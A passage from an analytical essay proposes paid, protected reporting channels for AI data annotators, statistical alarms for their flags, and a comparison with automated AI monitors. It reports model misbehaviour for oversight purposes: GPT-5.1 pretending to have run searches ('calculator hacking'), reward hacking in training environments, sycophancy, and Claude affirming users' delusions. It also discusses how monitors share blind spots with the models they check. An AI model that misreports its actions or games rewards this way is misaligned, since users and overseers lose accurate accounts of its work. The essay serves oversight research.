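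The penalties are also modest. According to LawAI, the maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53. A private lawsuit may worry a large company more, because an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer has to prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

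SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send each person who reports a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. This process would suit annotators well, and the updates address the Ugandan health worker's complaint because people who report learn what happened. The law does not prohibit a company from opening the same channel to its vendors' raters.

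### The case for a narrow law

Supporters of the final version argue that AI companies have trade secrets to protect. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told SF Public Press that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might use the protection unfairly against companies. The AI industry often has more contractors than employees, so including contractors could more than double the number of people protected.

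The second argument for the narrow scope is that people responsible for safety are likely to make better-informed reports, a point LawAI accepts even though it is mostly critical of that scope. An annotator who sees a single alarming answer usually can't tell whether it came from a model the company plans to release or from an experiment designed to provoke it.

Business groups objected to the special rules altogether. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argue that existing law already protects people who report illegal conduct and draws a clear line. They say that researchers who try new things often disagree about what is dangerous, so a law based on danger leaves both sides unsure of what it covers.

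Some of the bill's early supporters were among its critics. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers, said that the broadest scope protects both the people who report and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency advocacy group, told SF Public Press that the protections had shrunk to certain people in certain parts of a company. The newspaper compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that the federal laws cover contractors and let workers report hazards even when no law has been broken.

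SB 53 protects only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, not to the press, which weakens the trade secret argument against covering contractors. The law also exempts reports to the state from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before sharing a report. Covering contractors would have sent more reports to people who already have to keep such information confidential.

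The argument about expertise is a better reason for caution about reports to the government, because the attorney general's staff would be poorly placed to judge thousands of complaints about odd model behaviour. It doesn't apply when a rater tells the AI company that its model gives dangerous advice, because the company's staff are best able to check, and a mistaken report takes up a few minutes of their time. A law could protect anyone who works on a model, whether or not through a vendor, from retaliation for such reports to the company, and keep the higher threshold for reports to the state.

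### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further, covering the self-employed and people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The AI Act extended the directive to violations of that act from August 2026. A rater at a vendor in Dublin who reports such a violation therefore has protection that a freelancer in San Francisco lacks. To be protected, people who report need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. A confidentiality agreement can't take these rights away.

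The directive still concerns breaches of law. The AI Act gives raters more to report than SB 53 does, because developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. But a model's annoying verbal habit wouldn't count as a breach. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, so a rater in Nairobi or Manila probably couldn't rely on it in practice, even when rating a model that Europeans use.

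New York also protects contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But its law covers the activities of the reporter's own employer. A rater working for a vendor would be reporting a danger created by the vendor's client, and might have to argue that the vendor's own work was part of it.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover independent contractors as well as employees, and protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no one had broken a law. That would be much closer to what annotators need. The bill had not become law when SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

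Without waiting for any of these laws, an AI company that buys annotation can require the vendor, by contract, to exempt flags from its confidentiality agreements and not to remove anyone for reporting in good faith. The rater might not be able to enforce that contract, but the company could withhold payment from a vendor that broke it.

### Is it fair to ask?

A more basic objection to the whole proposal is that an early warning channel asks annotators to do extra work for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, usually without pay and at some risk. Many of them already have low pay, little security and little say over their work. The company and its users benefit if a warning is right, but an annotator whose warning is wrong has lost time and may look difficult. Workers in precarious jobs already leave more of their own injuries unreported, so a voluntary channel would probably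 get the fewest reports from the people with the most to lose.

A company could also use the reporting channel to shift blame onto annotators. After a harmful release, it might say that hundreds of them had seen the model's answers and none had raised a concern. This would be unfair to people who had three minutes per answer and didn't know which model had written it.

Paid reporting time partly addresses the objection. A company could pay every annotator for 15 minutes a week to write down anything odd, whether or not they had anything to report. Because the pay wouldn't depend on filing a flag, it would give nobody a reason to invent one. For someone working 29 paid hours a week, this would add 0.9% to the wage bill, and on a $500,000 data contract it would cost at most about $4,300. For annotators on hourly pay, the company would also need to exclude those 15 minutes from their productivity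 figures.

Keeping flags separate from quality scores would deal with much of the risk. The vendor shouldn't be able to mark an annotator down for a flag that turns out to be mistaken. It also shouldn't penalise annotators who never flag anything, or they will start reporting trivial problems to protect themselves.

Sending reports directly to the AI company or an independent body would keep the vendor from learning who had complained. However, the vendor's staff can sometimes clear up a confusing instruction in minutes, and direct reports would bring those questions to engineers instead. Annotators could have both routes and choose between them. The direct route would need to hide the annotator's identity from the vendor even when the company asks follow-up questions, which it could send through the reporting system.

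These measures would make reporting cheaper and safer, but they wouldn't make annotators' jobs secure. A company can pay for the 15 minutes, protect the annotator who raised the flag, and still end the whole contract the following month for unrelated reasons. Longer contracts would help more and would also keep experienced annotators, but they would cost far more than $4,300, and a company that wants only labels has little reason to pay for them.

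## Telling a real signal from scattered complaints

A company that pays annotators to report problems will get flags every week, even when the model is working normally, so someone has to decide which flags point to a real fault. Some can be checked without statistics. If a rater reports that a model recommended ten times the correct dose of a medicine, an engineer can rerun the prompt and look at the answer. A flag like the one OpenAI's testers raised about GPT-4o, that the model felt slightly off, is harder to handle because it gives the engineer nothing specific to check.

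### Ten flags in a normal week

Suppose 500 raters work on a model and 2% of them flag something in a normal week, so the company expects 10 flags. In the week after an update, it gets 22. If raters act independently, the weekly number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of uncommon, unconnected events. With an average of 10, the chance of 22 or more flags is:

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{21}\frac{e^{-10}\,10^k}{k!}\approx 0.0007$$

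Chance alone would produce that many flags about 7 times in 10,000 normal weeks, or once in 27 years.

The chance that the update is sound is a different figure, because it also depends on how common faults are and how much they increase flagging. Suppose again that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that a fault doubles each rater's chance of flagging something, from 2% to 4%. If the company asked only one rater, a flag would raise the chance of a fault from 10% to just 18%. With 22 flags from 500 raters, it rises to about 96%. Each flag doubles the odds of a fault, but each rater who flags nothing lowers them by about 2%, so it takes about 15 flags in the week to raise the chance of a fault above 10%.

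This works even if the raters don't explain what is bothering them, because twenty-two vague flags are still more than twice the usual number.

### Chat groups and news stories

The calculation fails if raters influence one another. Suppose the 500 raters belong to 100 chat groups of five, and whenever one member posts a strange answer, all five flag it. The company still gets 10 flags in an average week, but they come from only two incidents. Five incidents produce 25 flags. With an average of two incidents a week, five or more happen in about 5% of weeks, so a total that would occur once in 27 years if raters acted independently occurs two or three times a year.

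Raters who never talk to each other can also produce duplicate flags if they see the same output. When a project gives each answer to five people for quality control, one bizarre answer can produce five flags. Those flags are good evidence that the answer is bad, but weak evidence of how often the model writes such answers. The company should therefore count separate outputs and separate groups of raters as well as flags. It could also ask raters whether they had heard about the problem before they noticed it.

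News coverage can influence far more people at once. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) tracked reports of side effects before and after the media covered patients' complaints. Reports to the national centre averaged 6 a month before the coverage and 25.5 while newspapers were running the story. They then fell back to about their original level, before averaging 79 a month during four months of television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from less than one a month to 24.

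MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice ordinary symptoms and blame the medicine. But some patients may have had real side effects all along and learned from television that they could report them. The number of reports would rise in both cases, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. *Health Scares*, a review of how such alarms spread, describes a similar rise in reports about the HPV vaccine after newspapers covered its side effects.

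After the press covered GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, a rater at any AI company would have been more likely to notice and flag flattery. Flags raised before a story breaks are therefore stronger evidence than flags raised after it, so the company should record when each one arrived.

### How drug agencies compare rates

Drug safety agencies also often don't know how many people take each medicine. A commentary on side effects in dogs, *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, illustrates this problem with two human painkillers. In 2024 there were 727 reports of suspected reactions to paracetamol and 10 for meloxicam, but the difference may only mean that far more people take paracetamol.

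Agencies get around this by asking what share of each drug's reports mention a particular reaction. Let $a$ be the number of reports that link the drug to that reaction and $b$ the number that link it to any other reaction. Let $c$ and $d$ be the same two numbers for all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual thresholds for a closer look: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square score of at least 4. The chi-square threshold screens out most differences due to chance.

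An AI company could use the same formula with model versions in place of drugs. Suppose raters have filed 200 flags about a new version, 18 of them (9%) because it claimed to have done something it hadn't. Of 4,000 flags about other versions, 120 (3%) were for the same reason. The ratio is 3 and the chi-square score is about 20, so someone should investigate. The company doesn't need to know how many answers raters read from each version.

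But the ratio depends on everything else that people report. If the new version also flatters users and that draws 200 extra flags, the 18 flags about invented actions become 4.5% of the total. The ratio falls to 1.5, below the threshold, even though the model invents actions just as often. Drug safety researchers call this masking. The method also misses any fault that all versions share, since the ratio would be about 1.

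Cutroneo and colleagues list other weaknesses:

- Publicity encourages reports of whatever reaction is in the news.
- Duplicates can create a pattern from a single case, and some remain in a database even after cleaning.
- Patients may already be at risk because of the illness the drug treats. Diabetes itself makes pancreatitis more likely, for instance, so diabetes drugs can look guilty. A version that gets mostly programming tasks would similarly attract more flags about faulty code.

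Agencies use the ratio to choose which reports an expert should read first. It doesn't measure risk, and studies comparing it with measured risks found only a weak to moderate correlation. It works best for rare, distinctive conditions in which a drug is often the cause, and poorly for common ones such as heart disease. For the same reason, it would probably be more useful to an AI company for detecting strange new model behaviors than for detecting the factual errors that every model makes.

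### The goblin ratio

OpenAI had better data when it looked into ChatGPT's goblins, because it could count the word in the model's responses and didn't have to rely on complaints. The "Nerdy" personality's 2.5% of responses contained 66.7% of mentions, so mentions per response were this many times as frequent there as elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large. OpenAI also reasoned that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had merely picked up an internet trend. The ratio helped locate the problem, but it would have been a poor measure of whether the problem was getting worse. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the ratio changed little even as the habit grew in both places.

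The count was possible only because someone had already named the word to look for. That example made others easier to find. A later search of training data for GPT-5.5 turned up the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI could instead have compared the frequency of every word between versions. But if it checked 20,000 words with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 20 would stand out by chance, along with words that had become more common for good reasons. Someone would still have had to read the list and question why the model was mentioning goblins more often.

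### Alarms that update with each report

The more often a company checks its raters' flags for a problem, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated every week for a year, has a 93% chance of raising at least one. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) describes a common solution in medicine called MaxSPRT, which the US Food and Drug Administration often uses. MaxSPRT sets a stricter threshold to account for the repeated checks.

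Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a similar alarm for reports about any system, including AI. It looks for groups that appear among the reports much more often than their share of the population would suggest. After $t$ reports, the simplest version raises an alarm about a group if the number of reports from it reaches:

$$t\beta\mu+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2.07\,t\,\ln\left(\frac{G\,(2+\log_2 t)^2}{\alpha}\right)}$$

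Here $\mu$ is the group's share of the population, $\beta$ is the factor by which it must be overrepresented to cause concern, and $G$ is the number of groups. The first term is the number of reports expected from a group that is overrepresented by exactly $\beta$. The second allows for chance variation and for checking after every report. If the reports are independent, the probability of ever raising a false alarm about any group is at most $\alpha$, however long the system runs.

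The groups can also be subjects instead of people. Suppose a company sorts rated outputs into 20 subjects, and 10% of the outputs are about medicine. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\alpha$ at 10%, the alarm would go off if at least 43 of the first 100 flags were about medicine. After 400 flags, the threshold would be 126, or 31.5%, because chance affects the percentage less as the number of flags grows.

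Medical raters may be more willing to report failures, and $\beta$ allows for this. If they file at most 25% more flags per failure than the average rater, and medical flags are overrepresented by a factor of 2, then failures are at least 1.6 times as common in medicine as overall. The company has to estimate the 25% limit from other evidence, such as planted failures.

Dai and colleagues tested three versions of their alarm on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They fed in the reports in the order they arrived in 2021 and compared 29 groups by age and sex. With $\beta$ at 2, the three versions raised an alarm for men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between 22 February and 28 March. Dai and colleagues think this may have been faster than the analyses that actually identified young men as the group at risk.

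However, they had selected only reports that mentioned myocarditis, so someone would have had to suspect it first. They suggest that doctors' early case studies could have raised that suspicion, much as the few goblins one researcher had seen did at OpenAI. Their alarm can show who a known problem affects or where it is concentrated, but it can't detect a new one. One of their goals for future research is to develop methods that form hypotheses as reports come in.

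### What to do with vague descriptions

Before a company can count reports of a new problem, it has to recognise that differently worded reports describe the same thing. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues built a tool called Deblinder to help developers do this (*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, 2021). They showed crowd workers photographs in which an AI model had misjudged whether people were wearing glasses, and asked why it might have failed. Deblinder extracted key phrases from the 163 replies and displayed them on a map, with similar ideas close together and common ones in larger type.

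Ten AI practitioners, mostly doctoral students, used the map to look for patterns. Seven suspected that the model had trouble with thin, clear or missing frames, and five suspected that it had trouble with dark lenses. The researchers also collected 55 reports about a model that wrote captions for photographs of animals. The word "frisbee" stood out on the map of those reports, because the model often described standing dogs as holding a frisbee.

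Cabrera and colleagues warn that such reports don't prove a pattern. They include only failures, so the model might handle most people with clear-framed glasses well. The workers' explanations could also be wrong. The real problem might be glasses worn low on the nose, for example. Developers therefore tested their ideas on new photographs, or edited an existing one to see whether the model's answer changed. When the researchers retrained the model with about 670 extra images that matched the suspected weaknesses, it usually improved more than with a similar number of ordinary images.

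The experiment shows that people can describe failures usefully, but it doesn't show whether they would notice them, because the workers already knew the model had got every photograph wrong.

Researchers have studied how ordinary users find faults in algorithms, and language models can now sort free text. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups conversations that nobody has reported. But when Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, they knew of no public system in mainstream use that collected individual reports about an AI system, combined them over time and acted on the results.

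Two American databases show why combining reports matters. The consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply, but the regulator doesn't analyse the complaints together. The database as a whole has apparently never led to enforcement or new laws. Health officials check a database of reported vaccine reactions for those that people report unusually often, and have discovered several side effects that way. An AI company could easily end up with the first kind of system if it answered and closed each flag without analysing the flags together.

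For annotators, a short form with three questions would collect most of what is needed.

**What did you notice?** The answer should be at least a sentence, because Cabrera and colleagues tried short tags and found that they lost too much detail. They recommend asking how the model failed when it could fail in many ways, and asking why it failed when the error is obvious. For chatbots, "how" is usually the better question. Any rater could have reported seeing three goblins in a day without being able to guess that a reward for nerdiness was causing them.

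Any estimate of how bad a problem could be is only a guess, so it shouldn't affect the count of flags. It does help decide which flags to read first, because one plausible report of a dangerous answer deserves attention even in a week with few flags.

The form should ask "Is this different from the previous version?" and allow the answers "worse", "better", "about the same" and "can't tell". Raters who don't know which version they are reading can instead compare unlabelled answers from both. This lets the company test an impression even when raters can't explain it. Suppose 40 testers each pick the version that feels more off, and 28 pick the new one. If they were picking at random, 28 or more would pick the new version only about 8 times in 1,000. OpenAI could have run this test on GPT-4o before deciding whether a few testers' doubts justified a delay.

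Any open form can also attract people who want to manipulate the result. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings. Annotators in a dispute with their vendor could do something similar, although their complaint might be about conditions that really do make their own ratings worse. Reading the descriptions and re-running the prompts would help separate manipulation from real problems.

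### Missed failures and false alarms

A company also has to choose how many flags should trigger an investigation. The table uses the earlier example of 500 independent raters and 10 expected flags a week.

| Flags that trigger an investigation | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubling in the first week | Chance of catching a tripling in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 a year | 84% | 99.8% |
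| 19 | One every 2.7 years | 62% | 99% |
| 22 | One every 27 years | 36% | 95% |

Waiting for 22 flags nearly eliminates false alarms, but the company would usually fail to catch a fault in its first week even if it doubled the rate of flags. If an investigation means a day or two of re-running prompts, 16 is better, since two or three wasted investigations a year take little time. But if the company keeps a separate count for each of 50 kinds of failure, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 130 false alarms a year, and staff might stop taking alarms seriously.

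Dai, Gradu and colleagues found that stricter alarms can be much slower. In a simulation based on American mortgage applications, the alarm went off when a group was overrepresented by a set factor among people reporting that a bank had refused them a loan. Raising that factor from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average number of reports that one version of the alarm needed from 638 to about 16,400. The groups it found first were somewhat worse off, with unfair refusals about twice as common as average, up from 1.7 times. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it later, which their method allows without invalidating the results.

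### When more reports are good news

With all of these methods, a change in reporting can look like a change in the model. In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson expected the best-led of eight hospital units to have the fewest drug errors. Over six months, investigators looked for errors by reviewing patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, the detected rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days and was higher in units where staff rated their nurse manager more highly (a correlation of 0.74).

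Edmondson concluded that people in the better-led units were probably more willing to report their mistakes. The manager's coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error figures, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the detected error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

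These correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight units, and Edmondson acknowledged that her data couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light. Even so, a vendor whose raters file few flags isn't necessarily working with a better model or running a better project.

Training alone can increase reporting, as it did for drug reactions, so a company that trains its raters in the week of a model update should expect more flags even if the model hasn't changed. To find the cause of an increase, the company can check which categories of flags rose. A rise in every category suggests that raters are reporting more readily, while a rise in only one suggests a change in the model, unless that category has been in the news.

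Planted failures provide a more direct check. Suppose raters flagged 8% of them before the training and 16% afterwards. If their other flags also doubled, a normal week would now bring about 20 instead of 10, and the 22 flags that looked like a once-in-27-years event would be ordinary.

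## Human reports compared with automated monitoring

A company could avoid many of these difficulties by using AI in place of annotators. An automated monitor is an AI model or classifier that reads outputs in bulk and marks those that look wrong. It can read millions of conversations in the week that 500 raters take to file a couple of dozen flags. Fear of losing a job and pressure to meet time targets don't affect what it reports. The company can also run the same monitor on last month's conversations to check whether a problem is new, and can replace the monitor when a better model comes out.

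### OpenAI's AI judges

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used automated monitors to look for failures nobody had thought to test for. Reasoning models acting as judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it and picked out those in which the user's mood got worse. They then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause the change, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar cases by theme.

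These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data and got one that deleted entire rows, which became clear only when the user ran it and complained. A rater reading the code beforehand would have had to guess what the user wanted. In another, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same follow-up question. Each question was harmless alone, but the judge could see the repetition because it had the whole conversation.

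Sheahan also compared three models as judges, using a mix of real conversations and red-teaming. Human experts labelled how serious each problem was, and the judges scored it from 0 to 7. GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts' labels, followed by o3's and then o1's. GPT-5 was also the best at finding real problems without raising false alarms. OpenAI had released o1 only about a year earlier, and Sheahan concludes that it wasn't good enough for this work. Any advantage people have over monitors today could therefore disappear quickly. But because the experts' labels served as the correct answers, a judge that found a real problem the experts had missed would have been marked wrong.

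Doubling the chance of finding a violation is useful, but a search limited to unhappy users would still miss most violations. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations. If those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they account for only about 10% of all conversations with violations. The judges would set aside the other 90%.

### Failures that users like

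Some of the missing failures make users happier. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to read 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, or in which the user left moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

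Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100. In some, Claude told people that they really were the target of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. A team of raters reading 20,000 randomly chosen conversations would expect to see about 15 severe cases. Those cases would be spread among many raters, and each rater might think theirs was a one-off.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. A search for worsening moods would tend to miss these conversations. It would also tend to miss GPT-4o's flattery, which users seemed to like too. Raters have less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at someone else, so they are a useful check on any method that relies on users' reactions.

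Anthropic's monitor could find these cases because it compared conversations with written definitions instead of relying on the user's mood. People had to write those definitions first and check the results afterward. The monitor's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of cases, but this is a lenient test, since a monitor that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening model also discarded slightly more than one in ten of the conversations the researchers wanted to keep.

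### Testing a new model on old conversations

Annotators often see a model before its release, when there are no real conversations with it to monitor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way OpenAI has found to reduce this advantage. The researchers cut off past ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next answer. An automated audit then looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders counted how often each known kind occurred.

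Williams and colleagues tested the audit on several GPT-5 models, mostly in retrospect. It would have caught "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1, which had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A rater who saw only the final answer would have been unlikely to notice. But this was a single, fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about by the time of the test, and the researchers call the result limited evidence.

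The method was less reliable at predicting how common a failure would be. In 84% of cases where a failure's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. But for GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, and the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did at least as well overall.

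A simulation of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs three times in 100,000. Few annotation projects could match that. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, even a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including an example. Old conversations also can't show how people will use a new feature. If the next version can make purchases, a company can ask annotators to try buying things with it before release.

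Outsiders can use a similar method. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting predictions were typically within a factor of three or four of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents as for the rest. An independent body that received an annotator's report about ordinary chat could use this method to estimate how widespread the problem was without the company's private data. It would need a more accurate method for reports about agents.

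### Shared blind spots

An automated monitor is often similar to the model it checks, so it may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This happened more often among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

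Some of this overlap may mean that certain wrong answers are tempting, in which case people might choose them too. The rest is a problem for any company that adds a second monitor to cover the first one's weaknesses. Two monitors that each miss 20% of failures would together miss only 4% if their misses were unrelated, but the full 20% if they missed the same ones.

Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model as the judge to compare 15 models from four companies, and worried that it might favour other OpenAI models. They repeated the test with an older OpenAI model as the judge and got almost the same ranking, with only 5 of 105 pairs of models in a different order. This is weak reassurance, because both judges could have the same bias. The ranking also closely matched one from Petri, a testing tool developed at Anthropic, which is more encouraging. But a ranking averages over thousands of answers,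 so two methods can produce similar rankings and still miss the same rare failure.

In that comparison, Sheahan and Carroll gave the judge no list of failures and asked it to mark anything it considered misaligned. Monitors therefore don't always need a rule or an unhappy user. They do need to classify the behaviour as a problem, though, and one answer with a goblin in it gives a judge little reason to do so. Monitoring may also get harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, that newer models are becoming harder to oversee.

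### How much people still read

People can only compensate for these blind spots if they still read what models write. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback remains central to the later stages of training, although developers now also use a lot of AI-generated data. In September, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that a single OpenAI project can include more than 10,000 contractors. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. These sources don't show whether the number of annotators is rising or falling, but the share of outputs that a person reads is almost certainly falling.

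One reason is the growth of automated training environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, typically software or another AI model, scores the results. Vendors that used to sell mainly human labels, including Mercor and Surge, now sell environments as well. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people in the industry for a newsletter published by the research group Epoch AI, and several wanted tasks that a model could solve at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task written by one person can therefore produce more than a hundred attempts that nobody reads.

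Annotators who once judged a chatbot's answers may now write the questions and the criteria for judging answers instead. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, describes a writer under the pseudonym Katya who found work through Mercor. She and several hundred others wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and managers called the AI company only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started. Someone doing this work might never see how a model answered her questions. Katya's next job was rating real users' conversations with a chatbot, which would have given her much more to report.

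People who build tasks know how a model is supposed to solve each one, which should make them better than ordinary raters at recognising reward hacking, a top concern that Barber and Denain's sources consistently named. But vendors often don't know how their customers use an environment, so a builder may never learn that a model found a way to cheat. A company could send each builder one or two of the highest-scoring attempts at their task and ask whether anything looks wrong. Half an hour of reading at $50 an hour would cost $25, compared with about $2,400 per task for the computing power used in training, according to an estimate Barber and Denain cite.

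### Comparing the two lists

There is little public evidence on how often people and monitors find the same failures. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that a monitor it runs on its own coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't. This is a good result for monitors, but how good depends on how many reports employees filed. If there were 10, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would have about a 6% chance of catching them all. With 100 reports, a perfect record would suggest that the monitor misses no more than about 3% of such cases. Employees also tend to report what is easy to notice, so the monitor may do worse on subtler failures.

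A sensible division of labour would have people name new oddities and monitors measure how common they are, much as happened with OpenAI's goblins. Monitors can also send people unusual cases that no existing rule covers.

To learn whether this division works, a company could keep two dated lists of confirmed kinds of failure, one from annotators and one from monitors. These are invented results for one year:

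| Found by | Kinds of failure | What the company should check |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 15 | Which list had it first |
| Monitors only | 45 | Whether annotators saw it, recognised it and had a way to report it |
| Annotators only | 10 | Whether the monitors lacked a rule, the evidence or the ability to recognise it |

The annotators found 25 failures and the monitors found 60. Fifteen failures were on both lists, which is 60% of the annotators' list and 25% of the monitors'. The capture-recapture estimate is that both groups missed about 30 more, but the true number is probably higher because obvious failures tend to end up on both lists.

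A failure should count as found by the monitors only if they flagged it before anyone set them to look for it. Otherwise the goblins would be credited to the software instead of the researcher who first noticed them. The annotators' list also has to be their own work, because a rater who submits a chatbot's critique adds an automated judgment to the human list. Cox reports that OpenAI's contractors are told not to use AI, and that vendors have fired people for doing so. One contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

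### What would make the human channel redundant

The case for relying on monitors alone would be strong if, over several releases, they had independently found every serious failure that annotators reported, at least as early as the annotators did. After 60 such failures without a miss, the company could be fairly confident that its monitors miss no more than about 5% of the kinds of failure that annotators report. It should keep separate counts for chat and agents, because success with one is weak evidence of success with the other.

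The annotators would also need to have been reporting failures reliably. If they flagged only 1% of planted failures, an empty list would show that the reporting channel was broken. The comparison also can't include failures that raters can't see, so a perfect score wouldn't mean that the monitors catch everything.

A company might reasonably stop sooner because of the cost. The 60-person panel described earlier would cost $468,000 a year. If it found four faults a year that the monitors had missed, finding each one would cost $117,000, which is cheap for a fault as serious as GPT-4o's but expensive for one as minor as the goblin fault.

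Even monitors that passed this test would replace only human reports about what models write. Stackhouse warned about how little time raters had to check Bard's answers, which a monitor could not have detected from the answers themselves.

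## What an AI lab does with a report, from triage to stopping a launch

Even a correct flag changes nothing unless someone acts on it in time. After the 2019 sign flip, OpenAI's researchers wished they had given their labelers something like Toyota's Andon cord. The real cord is less drastic than its reputation suggests, so it is easier to copy.

### What happens when a worker pulls the cord

Suppose a worker at a Toyota plant notices that a seatbelt fitting won't screw in properly, and pulls the cord. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) describes what happens next, drawing on *The Toyota Way Fieldbook* by Liker and Meier. An alarm sounds and a yellow light shows where the problem is. The line keeps moving towards a fixed position at the end of the work cycle, which may be 5 to 30 seconds away, while a team leader hurries over to help. Usually they fix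 the problem in time, and the leader pulls the cord again so that the line never stops.

If they can't fix it, the line stops at the fixed position, where workers are between steps, because stopping them halfway through a step could cause new mistakes. Only one segment stops at first, because small buffers between segments keep the others supplied for a few minutes. Toyota UK's *Andon* says the cord "automatically halts production", but the company told a reader who questioned this that the line stops only if nobody resolves the issue in time.

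*The triumph of lean production*, a 2007 BBC News article, reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. Gemba Academy, a training company, cites a virtual tour of the same plant that gave a figure of 5,000 a day, or about 12 times as many over a five-day week. The higher figure may include routine calls for parts or help. Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled a similar cord twice a week.

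Ford's plant can't have had a thousand times fewer problems. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker gave Lean Blog another explanation. Ford had created team leaders to answer the cord, but its finance department then compared the plant with one that had no such leaders and warned that the job might be cut unless it proved worthwhile.

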